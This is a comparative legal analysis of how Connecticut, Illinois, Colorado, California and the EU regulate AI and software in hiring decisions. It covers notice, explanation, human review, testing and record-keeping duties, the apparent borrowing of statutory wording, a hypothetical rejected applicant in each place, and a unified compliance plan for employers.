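| Scope | Software output that meaningfully alters an employment decision | Civil rights: software that makes or assists employment decisions. Privacy: software that replaces human decisions | AI for recruiting, selecting and managing workers | Software that materially influences decisions on jobs, housing, credit and other areas | AI used in recruitment, hiring and other employment decisions |
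| Notice before use | Yes, six items before the decision | Yes (privacy) | Yes | Yes, but a posted link is enough | Yes, contents unsettled |
| Reasons after a decision | No | On request (privacy) | On request | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | No |
| Human review | No | Only if the employer offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | Under the GDPR, for decisions by software alone | On request, if commercially reasonable | No |
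| Required testing | No | No, but a risk assessment (privacy) | Yes, by the provider | No | No |
| Private suits | For discrimination, not missing notices | For discrimination, not missing notices | Under the GDPR and national discrimination laws | For discrimination, not missing notices | For discrimination and missing notices, after a charge |
| Start date | October 1, 2026 (discrimination); October 1, 2027 (notices) | October 1, 2025 (civil rights); January 1, 2027 (privacy) | August 2, 2026 (chatbots); December 2, 2027 (high-risk systems) | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2026 |

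### Which provisions Connecticut may have borrowed

Two legislatures can arrive at similar rules independently, since requiring employers to tell people about hiring software is a fairly obvious idea. Long runs of matching words are better evidence of borrowing, especially if the words are unusual.

The testing provisions in Connecticut's SB 5 and California's regulation both list the quality, efficacy, recency and scope of the testing, in that order, followed by the results and the response to them. Before the Senate's final amendment, SB 5 also referred to a "lack of evidence" of testing, like California's regulation. The drafters almost certainly started from California's regulation or from a text based on it.

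Connecticut's list of excluded software also appears to derive from California's civil rights regulations. It includes word processing, spreadsheets, map navigation, web hosting, calculators and databases, in nearly the same order as California's list. Map navigation has so little to do with hiring that two drafters are unlikely to have thought of it independently. Illinois's postponed rules contain almost the same list, so the wording had spread beyond California by May 2026.

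Illinois's list of covered decisions is the closest to Connecticut's. Both lists include renewal of employment and selection for "training or apprenticeship", and both end with tenure and the "terms, privileges or conditions of employment". Illinois enacted its AI provision in 2024, well before SB 5, and the state's general ban on job discrimination uses the same phrases.

SB 5's definition of a covered tool is closest to Colorado's. Both laws describe technology that "processes personal data and uses computation" to generate output, and both list predictions, recommendations, classifications, rankings and scores in that order. California's privacy rules begin their definition similarly. Connecticut and Colorado also use the same six verbs, including "configured" and "licensed", to limit the supplier's duty. Senator Maroney's unsuccessful amendment used Colorado's phrase about "meaningfully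 altering how" someone makes a decision.

Connecticut can't have copied these words from Colorado's enacted law, because SB 5 passed the legislature on May 1, 2026, and Governor Polis didn't sign SB 26-189 until May 14. The statutes don't show whether Connecticut used a Colorado draft, Colorado used Connecticut's bill, or both worked from a common text.

SB 5 resembles the EU's AI Act more in ideas than in wording. Both separate the supplier's duties from the employer's, and both require that people be told when they are interacting with software, unless it is obvious. But the EU places this disclosure duty on providers, while Connecticut places it on deployers. Colorado's 2024 Act already had a similar exception for interactions that a reasonable person would find obvious. European law may have influenced Connecticut through earlier American bills, including Maroney's proposals on high-risk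 systems. SB 5 omits the most distinctive European duties, such as risk management and trained human oversight.

King and Ray's description is a fair guide to the concepts, but someone interpreting a disputed phrase in SB 5 would learn more from Colorado and Illinois than from the EU. A decision from another state would not bind a Connecticut court, but it could be persuasive, particularly on the testing factors, where California's text is very similar.

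### One rejected applicant in five places

Suppose Ruth, who is 56, applies in January 2028 for an accounting job at a large company. SampleRank gives her 38 points out of 100, partly because it misreads a two-year job as two months. The company rejects her without anyone reading her application. Suppose also that she lives and applies in each place in turn, that the software is new enough for every rule to apply, and that the rules have not changed by then.

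**In Connecticut**, Ruth gets the most specific notice that any of the four American states clearly requires. It tells her SampleRank's name, which data it reads, where the data come from and how the company will assess them. After the rejection she learns nothing more, not even her score or the mistake about her job, and she can't demand a correction or a review. If she suspects age discrimination, she normally has 300 days to complain to the Commission, whose investigation might uncover the score and the mistake. If the company never sent the notice, she can report it to the attorney general.

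**In Illinois**, the company should tell her that it uses AI, but it may not have to say much else unless the state has adopted detailed rules by then. She has no right to the score or a review. If the company never sends the notice, she can file a charge over that alone. She can also allege that the software has a discriminatory effect on older applicants, and she has two years to file. The company could argue that SampleRank is not AI because it uses fixed points, but that would not protect it from an ordinary age discrimination claim.

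**In Colorado**, the company has to write to Ruth within 30 days and explain SampleRank's role. She can then ask what data it used, find the mistake in the length of her old job, and have it corrected. She can also ask a person to reconsider her application. The company has to review only those of the 360 rejected applicants who ask. If 30 do, at three minutes each, the work takes an hour and a half. An objection that this review is not commercially reasonable would be more convincing if the job had already been filled and nothing remained to reconsider. If the company ignores Ruth, she can complain to the attorney general but can't sue over the missing explanation.

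**In California**, the privacy rules apply because nobody read her application. The notice must describe how SampleRank works and whether she can opt out. The company will probably rely on the hiring exception to refuse an opt-out. After the rejection, she can ask how the software processed her data and how the company used the result, and the answer may include her score. The company normally has 45 days to respond and can extend that to 90. The privacy act also gives her a general right to correct inaccurate data, but the company doesn't have to reopen the decision unless it chose to offer an appeal. She has three years to file an age discrimination complaint with the state's Civil Rights Department and can obtain permission to sue. Her score should still exist under the four-year record rule.

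**In the European Union**, say in Dublin, the company must tell Ruth that it uses a high-risk system, and she can ask for an explanation of SampleRank's role and the main elements of the decision. The GDPR protects her further because no person considered her application. A company generally needs a specific legal ground to let software make such a decision alone. If that ground is her consent or the need to enter into a contract, she can give her side, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene. The company would have a weak argument that its recruiter made the decision, because the recruiter chose among 40 other people, and the EU's highest court held in 2023 that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies on it heavily. Ruth can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

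Ruth has the best chance of correcting the mistake in Colorado and the EU, where she can ask for the decision itself to be changed. Colorado also requires the company to explain her rights in its letter, so she doesn't need to know the law beforehand. Connecticut's more detailed notice is useful mainly before she applies. It might prompt her to list the exact dates of each job more clearly, but she wouldn't learn from it that the software had misread them.

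### What one set of procedures could cover

An employer that hires in all five places could begin with a single inventory of every program whose output might influence recruitment, hiring, pay, promotion, discipline or dismissal, whether or not the supplier calls it AI. This inventory would include some tools that Connecticut does not cover, such as software that targets job advertisements, but one based only on Connecticut's definition would leave out tools that carry duties in Illinois and the EU.

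An employer could also use one core notice everywhere. It would contain Connecticut's six items plus the software's developer, the types of job, and how to request a disability accommodation. The employer could put it in the job posting and again at the start of the application form, before collecting any data. This is early enough for Connecticut, California and Colorado, and it follows the approach in Illinois's postponed rules. Plain language and translations would help meet Colorado's requirement that notices be reasonably accessible to people with limited English.

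A Connecticut employer could voluntarily give every rejected applicant the explanation Colorado requires and offer a human review on request. To make the review useful, the reviewer should read the application before seeing the score. A company that already has to do this in Colorado would spend little more to do it in Connecticut, but a small Connecticut employer with no applicants elsewhere has less reason to.

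An employer could use the same bias test as evidence in all four American states, provided the test covers the jobs and applicants in each. It could also ask suppliers for the documentation the EU requires of them and use it to write its American notices.

Some procedures have to stay separate:

- **California** needs a risk assessment, a process for access requests, and either an opt-out or a documented reason for refusing one. The notice needs an extra passage on these rights, which would mislead applicants elsewhere.
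- **Colorado** limits supplier contracts. Its law voids clauses that shift the cost of a party's own discrimination to the other party, with an exception for developers whose customers misuse a product. A standard contract that makes the supplier pay for everything may therefore fail there.
- **Illinois** requires a check for zip codes used as a proxy. A separate statute also requires employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent first.
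- **The EU** requires assigned overseers, system logs and notice to workers' representatives, as well as a legal ground under the GDPR for any decision by software alone.

Record keeping is the hardest part to unify. Keeping application records for four years everywhere in the United States would satisfy California's rule and Colorado's three-year minimum, and preserve the scores in case an applicant complained in Connecticut. The employer can't automatically use the same period in Dublin, because the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. The employer would need a separate deletion schedule for European applicants, with an exception for records it needs in a dispute.
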